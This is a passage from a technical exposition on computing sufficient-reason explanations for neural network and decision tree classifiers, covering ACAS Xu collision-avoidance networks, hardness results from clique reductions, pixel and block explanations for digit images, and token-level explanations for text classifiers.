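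For an encounter that lies on the grid, rounding can make a minimum sufficient reason shorter but never longer. The encounter's completions on the grid are a subset of its completions in the continuous ranges, so every sufficient reason for the original network is also sufficient for the rounded one. A reason that is sufficient for the rounded network may not be sufficient for the original.

Rounding also makes the explanations more useful. For the original network, an explanation that fixes the intruder's heading covers only encounters with exactly that heading. For the rounded network, it covers every heading that rounds to the same grid value, a range of about 9 degrees.

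The same coarseness affects the advisories. An angle can be off by 4.5 degrees, which is almost 1,600 feet to the side at a distance of 20,000 feet. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because earlier simulations found that looking up the nearest table entry avoids collisions effectively.

A correct explanation of an advisory does not show that the advisory is safe. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the system in a closed loop, where each advisory turns the aircraft and so changes the next input. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from all situations in which the two aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 feet of each other, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether any could arise from a safe distance.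 They rounded positions, speeds and headings to keep the number of cases finite.

Bak and Tran usually found a collision within a minute, and the collisions also occurred when they replayed the encounters with the original, unrounded networks. In one collision, the aircraft had already left the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right when the angle to the intruder passed from $-180$ to $180$ degrees. These values describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input's range, and they suspect that the jump caused the collision. An explanation that named the angle would at least have pointed to the right feature.

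Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. They point out that such a proof does not show that the unrounded system is safe.

### Linear regions

Without rounding, we need a different way to make the problem finite. The neurons in these networks compute the ReLU ("rectified linear unit") function $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. A neuron is active if $z$ is positive. As long as the same neurons stay active, each neuron either always outputs $z$ or always outputs 0, so the network is a linear function of its inputs. A linear region is a set of inputs with the same active neurons.

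For example, this network has one input and three neurons:

$$s(x) = \max(0, 8x - 7) - \max(0, 16x - 16) + \max(0, 8x - 9)$$

The neurons become active at $x = 7/8$, $1$ and $9/8$, so there are four regions. The function is 0 in the first region, rises to 1 at $x = 1$ in the second, falls back to 0 in the third and stays at 0 in the fourth.

With $n$ inputs, the boundary where a first-layer neuron becomes active is a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. In five dimensions, 50 hyperplanes create at most 2,369,936 regions. The second layer can cut each region into up to that many pieces, and so on for later layers. If a network has $L$ layers, counting the output layer, and each of its $L - 1$ hidden layers has $w$ neurons, the number of regions is at most about $w^{(L-1)n}$. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers, so raising the exact one-layer bound to the sixth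 power gives a limit of about $10^{38}$ regions.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer in roughly $w^{(L-1)n}$ steps. Once we have the list, we can do the completion check with linear programming, which runs in polynomial time. Inside a region, the difference between the scores of two advisories is a linear function, and the fixed features and the ranges of the free ones are linear constraints, so linear programming can determine whether the network ever outputs another advisory there. Doing this for every region and every set of features multiplies the time by at most $2^n$.

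Real networks have far fewer regions than the bound allows, as *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes. A verifier can also skip most of these regions. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) checks three ACAS Xu properties by moving from region to region within the relevant part of the input space. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), a different exact method did not finish analysing one property within 48 hours for three of these networks.

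For a fixed number of layers, region enumeration is an XP algorithm with parameter $n$. It is not a fixed-parameter algorithm, because the width $w$ is part of the network's size and the exponent of $w$ in the bound grows with $n$. Doubling the width of a network with five inputs and six hidden layers multiplies the bound by $2^{30}$, about a billion. With yes/no inputs, doubling the width makes each run of the network take about four times as long but does not change the number of runs.

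### Hardness in the number of inputs

Froese and colleagues show that very probably no algorithm can confine the exponential growth to $n$. They study positivity, the problem of deciding whether a network with one output ever produces a positive number. For every fixed $L \geq 2$, positivity is W[$L-1$]-hard when the parameter is the number of inputs. It is therefore W[1]-hard with a single hidden layer, and this lower bound rises one level in the W-hierarchy with each additional layer.

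The proof for one hidden layer starts from a version of the clique problem in which the nodes of a graph have $k$ colours and the clique must contain exactly one node of each colour. Froese and colleagues build a network with $k$ inputs, one for each colour, in which the value of an input selects a node.

Take three colours and six nodes. We number the red nodes 1 and 2, the blue nodes 4 and 8, and the green nodes 13 and 21. The edges join 1 to 8, 1 to 13, 8 to 13, and 2 to 4. The network adds up two kinds of spikes:

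- Each node has a spike of height 1 around its number. The red input $r$ produces a spike near 1 and near 2, and the other two inputs work in the same way.
- Each edge has a spike of height 1 around the sum of its two numbers. For the edge from 1 to 8, the network produces a spike when $r + b$ is near 9, where $b$ is the blue input.

No two pairs of the numbers have the same sum, so a sum of 9 can only come from nodes 1 and 8. The input $(1, 8, 13)$ selects three nodes that are all joined to each other, so it produces three node spikes and three edge spikes, a total of 6. The input $(2, 4, 13)$ produces only 4, because node 13 is joined to neither of the others. If the output subtracts 5 from the total, it can be positive only when all six spikes are present, which requires a clique. In general, the network subtracts one less than $k + k(k-1)/2$, and it needs three neurons for every node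 and every edge.

The number of inputs $n$ equals the clique size $k$, however many nodes the graph has. A fixed-parameter algorithm for positivity with parameter $n$ would therefore give one for clique with parameter $k$. Ordinary NP-hardness proofs do not establish this implication, because the number of inputs in their networks grows with the size of the original problem.

Froese and colleagues also prove that region enumeration is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their extended paper appeared in September 2026, a month before that hypothesis was refuted. The W-hardness result still holds, but the optimality claim now depends on the same separate conjecture as the running-time bound for clique. An algorithm that decided positivity with an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$ could also be used to find cliques of size $k$ with an exponent that grows more slowly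 than $k$.

### The consequence for sufficient reasons

We can turn the clique network into a classifier that labels an input "alarm" when the network's output is positive and "clear" otherwise. When all inputs are 0, there are no spikes and the output is $-5$ in our example, so the class is "clear". The empty set is a sufficient reason for this decision exactly when no input is labelled "alarm". Checking this is the complement of the positivity problem, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for the completion check would again give a fixed-parameter algorithm for clique.

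Finding a subset-minimal reason is no easier. If the empty set is sufficient, it is the only subset-minimal reason, because every other sufficient set contains it. An algorithm that returns any subset-minimal reason therefore also decides positivity. Dropping features one at a time still takes only $n$ tests, but each test is a completion check. Contrastive explanations have the same problem, because one exists for the "clear" decision only if some input raises an alarm.

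The hardness theorem allows the inputs to be any real numbers, but it also holds when they are bounded, as distances and speeds are. All the spikes lie near the numbers assigned to the nodes, which need not exceed roughly the cube of the number of nodes, so the proof still works if every input ranges from 0 to that limit. Froese and colleagues use a similarly bounded input range to show that even approximating a network's largest output is hard. Adjusting the weights can rescale the inputs to lie between 0 and 1.

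However, the range must contain many distinguishable values. With 41 grid values per input, as in Jia and Rinard's method, a clique network could handle only small graphs, so rounding to a grid of fixed size avoids the hardness.

If the number of layers is unlimited, positivity is NP-hard even with a single input. One real number can encode a list of choices, just as 4,071,305 encodes 4, 71 and 305 in blocks of three digits. Froese and colleagues use the early layers to extract the entries one by one and the later layers to check them. A classifier with one continuous feature has only two candidate reasons, the feature itself and the empty set, but deciding whether the empty set is sufficient is still coNP-hard. A small number of features therefore helps only if the information in each feature or the depth of the network is also limited.

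These are worst-case results, and the ACAS Xu networks are much easier than the worst case. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) gave the tools 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. If every completion check finished within that limit, testing all 32 sets of features for one encounter would take at most about an hour. The checks may take longer, because a property such as the one in Jia and Rinard's test covers only 60 of the 860,672 grid points in the input space, whereas a short reason leaves several features free over their full ranges.

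### Injectivity, an easier problem

Some problems about ReLU networks do have fixed-parameter algorithms in the number of inputs. One is deciding whether a single layer of $w$ neurons is injective, meaning that two different inputs never give the same output. This problem is coNP-complete, and listing the regions takes about $w^n$ steps for $n$ inputs, but *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives an algorithm whose running time is $(n+1)^n$ times a polynomial. For five inputs and 50 neurons, $w^n$ is 312.5 million, while $(n+1)^n$ is 7,776 and stays the same for wider layers.

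A layer is injective exactly when, in every region, the active neurons' weights determine all $n$ inputs. The algorithm looks for a region where they do not. It starts with no neurons selected and repeatedly considers those that would add new information to the current selection. If all of these can be inactive at once, it has found such a region. Otherwise, at least one of them is active at every point in the remaining search space, though which one may vary. Helly's theorem on convex sets implies that some $n + 1$ of these neurons are enough to include an active one at every point. The algorithm tries selecting each of the $n + 1$ in turn, as the vertex cover algorithm tries both ends of an edge. Each choice adds information about one more dimension, so there are at most $n$ rounds.

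Positivity does not seem to allow this kind of search because it depends on the sum of all the neurons' contributions, which can cancel each other out, as they do on either side of a spike. Injectivity also loses its advantage with a second hidden layer, where Froese and colleagues prove in their later paper that detecting that a network is not injective is W[1]-hard.

### Random noise in the weights

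The spikes in the clique network depend on exact cancellation between large numbers, which training is unlikely to produce. Hard networks might therefore become easy after a slight random change to their weights. Something similar happens with the simplex method for linear programming, which is slow on specially constructed problems but fast on average after noise is added to them.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that noise does not make verification easy in general. An opponent chooses a network with weights between $-1$ and 1, and each weight then receives random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. If an exact verifier ran in polynomial expected time on every such network, there would be efficient randomized algorithms for all problems in NP. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons each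 use at most three inputs. The proof translates a satisfiability formula into a network so that the difference in output between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas grows with the number of clauses. The total effect of the noise grows at the same rate but stays smaller, so it almost never changes the answer.

This network has an input for every variable of the formula, so $n$ grows with the problem. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not rule out polynomial algorithms for a fixed number of inputs, and region enumeration is one such algorithm. The clique network has a small $n$, but it cannot simply replace this network in the proof, because its difference between the two cases is always 1 while its number of noisy weights grows with the graph. For networks with noisy weights, the completion check may still be fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs.

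## Digit images, pixel by pixel and block by block

MNIST, a standard test set for image classifiers, contains grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel is a feature, then $n = 784$, and $D = 256$ because a pixel can take 256 shades. There are $2^{784}$ sets of pixels to search, about $10^{236}$, and a completion check may cover up to $256^{784}$ images, about $10^{1888}$. Brute force on the loan program became impractical at around 40 features. MNIST images are also very small. Models that classify photographs commonly take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. The number of subsets of these values has more than 45,000 digits.

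Rounding helped with the aircraft but does not help here, because even if every pixel were black or white, there would still be $10^{236}$ images. Formal explanation tools for images therefore look only for subset-minimal reasons, not minimum ones, and usually let the free pixels vary just slightly.

### Dropping one pixel at a time

Most of these tools use a version of the deletion algorithm from the first section, which starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For each pixel of a digit, a verifier tries to prove that every completion still gets the same class when that pixel is freed along with those already free. If it succeeds, the pixel stays free, and otherwise the algorithm fixes it again permanently. The fixed pixels are a sufficient reason at every stage, so stopping early still gives a correct explanation, though a longer one.

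The algorithm needs 784 completion checks, one per pixel. Each check is a verification problem like those for the aircraft networks, and is just as hard in the worst case. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied this approach to MNIST digits, traffic signs and images from an aircraft navigation system. Its time limit was 300 seconds per check, so a single digit could in principle take 65 hours.

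The order of the pixels can greatly affect the result. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) compared several orders on MNIST. Going through the pixels in their stored order left 231 on average, while starting with those that have the least influence on the output left 153. We can't tell from these averages how small the minimum reason is, and finding it may require checking exponentially many sets.

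Networks with a very simple structure are an exception. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study models that pass each feature through its own small network and add up the results. One can rank the features by how much each could lower the total, as with the linear models in the first section, and the features at the top form a minimum reason. Once the ranking is known, a binary search finds how many are needed, using about ten checks for 784 features. But an additive digit classifier would score every pixel separately, so it could not take into account that several dark pixels together form a stroke.

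### How far the free pixels may vary

So far a completion could give the free features any allowed values. Most image tools let a free pixel's value change by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation radius. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a radius of 0.05 lets a pixel change by up to about 13 of its 256 shades, so a black background pixel can turn very slightly gray but can't become part of a stroke.

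An explanation's size depends heavily on the radius, so it means very little if the radius isn't given. A larger radius allows more completions, so minimum reasons can only stay the same size or grow, and in practice subset-minimal ones grow too. In one experiment by Bassan and colleagues, explanations of MNIST digits for the same network averaged 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 and 219 at 0.012.

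If the radius is small enough, no change to the image within it alters the class, so the empty set of pixels is a sufficient reason. Such an explanation gives no information about the digit, and *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) excludes these images from its averages.

Bassan and colleagues use a radius of 0.01 for digits and traffic signs, but only 0.001 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, because their network for it is not very robust. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so if the network's inputs run from 0 to 1, no other image in this format lies within 0.001 of the original. In that case, their CIFAR-10 explanations, which contain about 308 of 1,024 pixels, guarantee the prediction only against changes that such a file cannot record. For images in this format, the same guarantee would hold with no pixels fixed.

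These explanations are best understood as statements about robustness. They identify pixels where small changes might matter when the rest of the image may also change slightly. A person who asks why the program read a digit as a 7 probably wants to know what would happen if a stroke were missing, and answering that requires a radius close to 1.

### Making the checks faster

Much of the recent work aims to speed up the 784 checks. Bassan and colleagues run them on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike on the inputs being checked and add an error range that covers the resulting error. The smaller network then gives a range for each digit's score instead of a single number. If the lowest possible score for "7" is above the highest possible score for every other digit, the original network must also classify the image as "7", so the pixel can stay free.

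If the ranges overlap, the original network may or may not change its answer. The procedure takes an input on which the smaller network fails and runs the original network on it. If the original also changes its answer, the pixel must stay fixed. If it doesn't, the procedure splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10 percent of the neurons and adds another 10 percent each time, up to the full network if necessary.

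This reduced the average time for an MNIST digit from 208 to 122 seconds, and for a traffic sign from six and a half hours to under three. Given enough time, both methods reach the same explanation. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the ordinary method still had an average of 409 pixels fixed, while the new one had 204.

Methods that only sample completions are much faster. Anchors, a popular one, took about half a second per digit. However, Bassan and colleagues checked its explanations with a verifier and found that only 25 percent for digits and 3 percent for CIFAR-10 photographs were sufficient, even within the small radii above.

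Boumazouza and colleagues free many pixels at once. Checking each pixel separately is not enough, because pixels that pass on their own can still change the prediction together. Suppose the score for "3" is 5 points above the score for "8", and changing either of two pixels can reduce this lead by up to 3 points. Each pixel passes on its own, because a lead of at least 2 points remains. But changing both could put "3" 1 point behind "8".

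Their method calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel can reduce the lead, and frees a group of pixels only if their limits add up to less than the lead. In the example, three pixels with limits of 1, 1 and 2 points could all be freed together. With ten digits there are nine rivals, so a group's limits must add up to less than the lead over each one. Finding the largest such group is NP-hard, but a simple rule that always adds the pixel using the smallest share of any lead came within about nine pixels of the best solution on average. The method then recalculates the limits, which are tighter because fewer pixels remain undecided, and looks for another group. For one MNIST network, repeating this step reduced the average explanation from 190 to 122 pixels.

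An exact verifier then tries to remove the pixels that are left. Boumazouza and colleagues compared the full procedure with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX, at a radius of 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs:

| Network | VeriX+ | With group freeing |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
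| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

In a convolutional network, each neuron in the early layers takes input from only a small patch of the image. The new method was at least as fast in every case, but its explanations were longer in the third row. The table also shows that subset-minimality is a loose criterion. Both methods are designed to find subset-minimal reasons for the same images and networks, yet the average lengths of these reasons differ by 56 pixels in the first row.

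### When the verifier runs out of time

The deletion algorithm guarantees a subset-minimal reason only if the verifier completes every check. In practice, verifiers have a time limit. If a check times out, the pixel has to stay fixed, because the verifier hasn't proved that it can safely vary. The explanation is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a small network for breast cancer data that has nine input features. They also propose a variant that puts a feature in a separate "undecided" group when its check runs out of time, and lets it vary in all later checks. The two procedures give the following results:

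| Feature | Ordinary deletion | With an undecided group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | free | free |
| 6 | fixed, class can change | fixed, class can change |
| 7 | fixed, out of time | undecided |
| 8 | free | fixed, class can change |
| 9 | fixed, out of time | fixed, class can change |

The ordinary explanation consists of features 6, 7 and 9, but only feature 6 has been shown to affect the class. In the variant, feature 7 is free during the last two checks, so the verifier can search more completions, and in each check it finds one that changes the class. The variant's explanation is longer, with features 6 to 9, but for most of them the verifier has found a concrete example in which the class changes.

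A "class can change" result does not mean that every explanation containing the undecided features also needs feature 8. The variant keeps feature 8 because the class can change when features 7 and 8 both vary, but the ordinary procedure proved that feature 8 can vary without changing the class as long as feature 7 stays fixed.

Time limits hardly affect the results for tiny networks but largely determine them for larger ones. The largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested has about 230,000 ReLU neurons and comes from research on training networks that are easier to verify. With a limit of 60 seconds per check and a radius of 0.25, ordinary deletion took four hours per MNIST digit and kept 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier found no completion that changed the class. Deletion kept the pixels only because the verifier failed to prove that they could vary, so there is no evidence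 that any of them was needed.

On average, over only three images, the variant took 74 minutes and kept 457 pixels. For 207 of them it found a completion that changed the class, and the other 249 or so remained undecided. The next table gives the results for all four networks tested on MNIST; those for the two larger ones come from the variant.

| ReLU neurons | Radius | Pixels kept | Time per digit |
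|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The radius and training method also vary between rows, so the network's size is not the only reason for the increase. Still, an explanation that covers more than half the image is of little use to a reader, and a network with 230,000 neurons is small by current standards.

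### Grouping pixels into blocks

One way to reduce the number of features is to divide the image into $m$ blocks and treat each block as one feature. For example, sixteen blocks of 7 by 7 pixels cover an MNIST image. A set of blocks is sufficient if fixing every pixel in those blocks guarantees the class.

If a set of blocks is sufficient, so is the set of all pixels in those blocks, because fixing the blocks leaves exactly the same completions as fixing their pixels, and all of those completions get the same class.

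If the smallest sufficient set has $k$ pixels, then at most $k$ blocks suffice. The blocks that contain at least one of these pixels number at most $k$, since each pixel lies in only one block. Together they contain the whole sufficient set, and adding pixels to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. The argument works for any radius, as long as it is the same for pixels and blocks.

The number of blocks needed also has a lower limit. If $b$ blocks of $s$ pixels each are sufficient, then so are their $b \times s$ pixels, so $k$ is at most $b \times s$. For blocks of 49 pixels and $k = 100$, we need at least three blocks and at most all sixteen.

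The blocks containing the smallest pixel explanation may not be the smallest block explanation. Suppose two pixels in different blocks guarantee the class, and so do three pixels in a single block. The smallest pixel explanation has two pixels and touches two blocks, but the block containing the three pixels is enough by itself. To find the smallest block explanation, we have to search over sets of blocks.

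With sixteen blocks there are only $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ sets to search, and deletion takes 16 checks instead of 784. Finding a minimum block explanation may even be feasible for a very small network. When De Palma and colleagues ran ordinary deletion on their network with 20 neurons, a check took about a quarter of a second. If block checks take equally long, checking all 65,536 sets would take a little over four hours. For a network where every check reaches a 60-second limit, the same search would take 45 days and might not prove that any set is an explanation.

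Grouping pixels into blocks does not reduce the number of completions, because the network still receives individual pixels and each free pixel can vary independently of the others in its block. Freeing one block of 49 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, gives $256^{49}$ completions, or about $10^{118}$. When the whole image is one block ($m = 1$), the only sets to consider are the block and the empty set, but deciding whether the empty set is sufficient is the coNP-complete problem from the first section. A small number of blocks therefore does not make the problem tractable unless the completion check is easy for some other reason.

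### A digit classifier with sixteen blocks

The number of completions does shrink if the classifier itself takes only the blocks as input. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, built such a classifier from images of digits with 8 by 8 pixels. He divided each image into sixteen blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, added up the brightness values in each block and rounded the sum to one of four levels. Each input is therefore sixteen numbers with four possible values each, which gives $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. The classifier is a decision tree with 121 leaves that tests at most ten conditions per input. It classified 76.7 percent of the 540 held-out images correctly.

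Simas asked which blocks one could remove from every input and still recover every prediction, rather than the reason behind one decision. The remaining blocks are sufficient if any two inputs that agree on all of them get the same prediction.

Simas first considered only the held-out images, which give 510 different inputs after rounding. Whenever two of these inputs get different predictions, at least one of the blocks where they differ has to stay. This is the hitting set problem that also came up for the bank's table of past decisions. The pairs give 21,203 different sets of blocks, but only 19 matter, because each of the others contains one of those 19. Simas tried all 65,536 possible selections and found that the smallest ones that include a block from every set have eleven blocks, and that there are five of them.

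If all 4.3 billion inputs are allowed, every block except the one in the bottom left corner is necessary, which makes fifteen. One of the eleven-block selections leaves out this block and four others. For each of those four, including the one in the top left corner, Simas gives two inputs that differ only in that block and get different predictions.

The 510 inputs are only about one in eight million of all possible inputs, so it is not surprising that they miss some cases. But many of the 4.3 billion possible inputs look nothing like handwriting, and a bank that reads digits on cheques may never see them. For any collection of inputs that includes the 510, the answer lies between eleven and fifteen, because adding inputs can create new conflicts but never removes old ones. A more exact answer would require defining a plausible digit.

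### How the tree avoids enumeration

Each leaf of the tree corresponds to a box, a list of the levels each block can have in inputs that reach that leaf. The boxes cover all possible inputs, and every input in a box gets the same prediction, so Simas did not have to run the tree on 4.3 billion inputs.

Suppose one leaf predicts "3" when block 1 is at level 0 or 1 and block 6 is at level 3. Another predicts "8" when block 1 is at level 2 or 3 and block 6 is at level 2 or 3. Neither leaf restricts the other fourteen blocks. We can't remove block 1, because the two leaves' boxes overlap on every other block. If we set block 6 to level 3 and fix the other fourteen blocks at any levels, changing block 1 from level 1 to level 2 changes the tree's prediction from "3" to "8".

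A selection of blocks fails exactly when two leaves with different predictions overlap on every selected block. The tree's 121 leaves form 7,260 pairs, which a computer can compare in a fraction of a second. Running the tree on all 4.3 billion inputs would also be possible, taking 72 minutes at a microsecond per run. But a tree that reads all 64 original pixels, with 17 brightness values each, would have more than $10^{78}$ inputs, while the number of pairs would still depend only on the number of leaves.

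The same idea applies in principle to neural networks, with linear regions in place of the boxes, but a network can have far too many regions to compare.

### One decision and the whole classifier

The blocks that the tree tests on the way to a leaf are a sufficient reason for the decision, so each of the 4.3 billion inputs has a reason with at most ten blocks. The whole classifier needs fifteen because different digits depend on different blocks. Similarly, the loan program uses all four features, but the applicant with all four properties has a reason with only two.

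A laptop could also easily find the minimum reason for a single digit. Completion checks are simple for a tree, and running one for each of the 65,536 sets of blocks means looking at leaves about eight million times.

For the whole classifier, no search over sets is necessary if all combinations of levels are allowed. Simas proves that the smallest selection is then unique and consists of the blocks that matter individually, meaning that changing the block alone can alter the prediction for at least one input. Suppose blocks 1 and 2 don't matter individually. In any input, we can change block 1 and then block 2, and neither step alters the prediction, so changing both doesn't alter it either. The same argument works for any number of blocks.

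Both steps require the intermediate input to be allowed. That input is usually missing from the 510 held-out inputs, which is why there can be five different selections of eleven blocks. The argument also fails for a single decision, as the two pixels that reduced the lead of "3" over "8" show. Changing either pixel is harmless while the other has its actual value, but not once the other has changed. For one decision, "harmless" covers only changes from one image, whereas for the whole classifier it covers changes from every possible input.

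The two problems also differ in complexity. Barceló and colleagues showed that, for neural networks with yes/no features, deciding whether one decision has a sufficient reason of a given size is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Simas proves that, for logical circuits with all input combinations allowed, deciding whether a given number of inputs is enough for the whole classifier is only coNP-complete. There is no longer a choice between sets, so one only has to prove that the omitted inputs never matter. If some combinations are not allowed, this problem is also $\Sigma_2^p$-complete.

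### What a block tells a reader

The explanation "block 6 is at level 2" is harder to interpret than "the loan was refused because of a past default". It indicates roughly how much ink there is and where, but not what shape the ink has. In Simas's images, a block of four pixels is at level 2 if two of them are fully dark. These two may lie side by side, one above the other or diagonally, so the block could contain part of a horizontal, vertical or slanted stroke.

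If the classifier reads individual pixels and the blocks only serve the explanation, we can at least show the reader the relevant part of the image. But the explanation guarantees the class only if all 49 pixels in a block keep their values, or stay close to them. It doesn't show whether the edge of a stroke, its thickness or the gap next to it made the difference. Larger blocks make this worse. With one block for the whole image, every explanation has at most one feature, from which we learn only that the classifier would give the same answer to the same image.

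Single pixels are more precise than blocks but no easier to understand. Wu and colleagues found that the explanations for one of their digit networks included pixels scattered across the empty background. The network relied on the absence of white there to rule out other digits, such as an 8 or a 5. A person would say that the digit has no closed loop, which is a property of many pixels together and not of any fixed block. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize formal explanations in general for using low-level features such as pixels, which often have no conceptual meaning. They propose using named concepts instead.

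## A text classifier whose features are tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A long word such as "unhappiness" might become three tokens. In a text classifier, each position in the text is a feature, and its value is the token at that position.

Unlike pixels, most tokens mean something to a reader, so an explanation such as "the review counts as negative because it contains 'boring'" is easy to understand. But text differs from a loan form in two ways that make explanations harder to compute.

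First, $n$ varies from input to input. A tweet may have 20 tokens, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit of 922,000 input tokens for that model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and Google's *Long context* both list context windows of one million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so 922,000 tokens are about 2,300 pages. A varying $n$ also affects what an explanation means. If completions must have the same length as the original, a sufficient reason for a 20-token review guarantees nothing about the same review with one word added at the front, because every later token has moved to a new position.

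Second, each feature has many possible values. With 100,000 possible tokens, a text of 20 tokens has only about a million sets of positions to search, but $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ completions. At a microsecond per run, checking a set takes a tenth of a second if it leaves one token free, almost three hours if it leaves two, and 32 years if it leaves three.

Short contrastive explanations are still feasible to compute. Trying every replacement of a single token in this text takes about two million runs, or two seconds, and trying every replacement of two tokens takes 22 days.

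### A small number of tokens is not enough

A better algorithm might not need to go through all the completions, but very probably none has a running time of $f(n)$ times a polynomial, as another argument from the clique problem shows. With such a running time, a large vocabulary would be manageable as long as the text is short.

A text classifier can be built from any graph by using the graph's nodes as tokens. A text of $n$ tokens is a list of $n$ nodes, possibly with repeats. The classifier accepts a text if and only if its nodes are all different and every two of them are joined by an edge. It runs quickly because it only has to look up $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

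For $n \geq 2$, the classifier rejects a text that repeats one node $n$ times. The empty set is a sufficient reason for this decision exactly when the classifier rejects every text of length $n$. The accepted texts of length $n$ are those that list the nodes of a clique of size $n$ in some order. So the empty set is sufficient if and only if the graph has no clique of size $n$.

For example, let the tokens be Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee, and let the classifier accept a list of three different people who have all met each other. Suppose Ann has met Ben, Ben has met Cal, Cal has met Dee, and Dee has met Ann. No three of them have all met each other, so the classifier rejects every list, and the empty set is enough to explain the rejection of "Ann Ann Ann". If Ann and Cal also meet, the classifier accepts "Ann Ben Cal". The empty set is then no longer sufficient to explain the rejection, and neither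 is any single position, because the other two could be Ben and Cal. The minimum reasons have two positions, since any two show that the list repeats a name.

A fixed-parameter algorithm for the completion check with parameter $n$ would therefore give one for clique. Since the answer to the completion check is "yes" exactly when the answer to the clique question is "no", the check is co-W[1]-hard, meaning hard for the complements of the problems in W[1]. The difference from W[1]-hardness doesn't matter in practice, because an algorithm that answers one question also answers the other. The argument also applies to neural networks, since they can simulate any logical circuit. Subset-minimal reasons are again no easier to find.

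*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* also reduces from the clique problem in some of its hardness proofs, but it gives every node its own yes/no feature, so $n$ grows with the graph. When the features are tokens, the nodes are the values a feature can take, so $n$ is only the size of the clique.

As with the aircraft's grid, brute force is a fixed-parameter algorithm only if $n$ and $D$ are both parameters. Using $D$ as the only parameter does not help, because the completion check for networks is coNP-complete even when $D = 2$.

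A real tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, so $D$ is a constant and the theorem does not strictly apply. The algorithm is then technically fixed-parameter tractable, but $f(n)$ is $100{,}000^n$, which makes it impractical for all but very small $n$. A method that handles large vocabularies well must exploit some property of real classifiers that the clique classifier lacks.

### Which completions should count

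Almost all of the $10^{100}$ completions are strings that nobody would write. A reason that has to hold for all of them may be much longer than a reader needs. Considering only realistic texts can shorten the reason, as rounding can for the aircraft network, but enumerating those texts is still impossible. Even if only ten tokens were plausible in each position, 20 positions would have $10^{20}$ completions, and running the classifier on all of them would take three million years.

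Restricting the completions can also produce misleading reasons. Suppose a classifier uses only whether the second word is "Kong", and that in realistic texts "Kong" always follows "Hong". For a text that begins "Hong Kong", the first word is then a sufficient reason, even though the classifier doesn't use it.

In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2023) study this problem and propose comparing reasons by their coverage, the set of realistic inputs each reason applies to. They discard a reason if another covers everything it covers and more. "Kong" in second place covers every text that "Hong" covers, as well as texts that begin "King Kong", so it replaces "Hong".

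The number of superfluous reasons can be very large. In one of their examples, a classifier uses only the last of $n$ yes/no features, and a constraint makes that feature "yes" exactly when at least $n/2$ of the others are "yes". For $n = 20$ and an input with "yes" everywhere, any ten of the first 19 features form a subset-minimal reason, which gives 92,378 such reasons. When reasons are compared by coverage, only the last feature by itself remains.

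Comparing coverage makes the problem harder. Checking an ordinary sufficient reason is coNP-complete, but checking that no other reason has greater coverage is $\Pi_2^p$-complete, where $\Pi_2^p$ is the class of complements of problems in $\Sigma_2^p$. Cooper and Amgoud show that $n$ such checks are enough to find a suitable reason.

Cooper and Amgoud also consider a faster version that uses only the inputs in a stored sample, like the bank's table of past decisions. With $m$ texts in the sample, finding a subset-minimal reason takes about $m \times n^2$ steps, or 250 million for 25,000 reviews of 100 tokens each. The reasons are valid only for the sample and can contradict each other. In their example, the reason for classifying a mouse as a mammal is that it milks its young, and the reason for classifying an eagle as not a mammal is that it lays eggs, but a platypus does both. A rare word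 in a review can also be a reason by itself, just as the applicant's exact income was in the bank's table.

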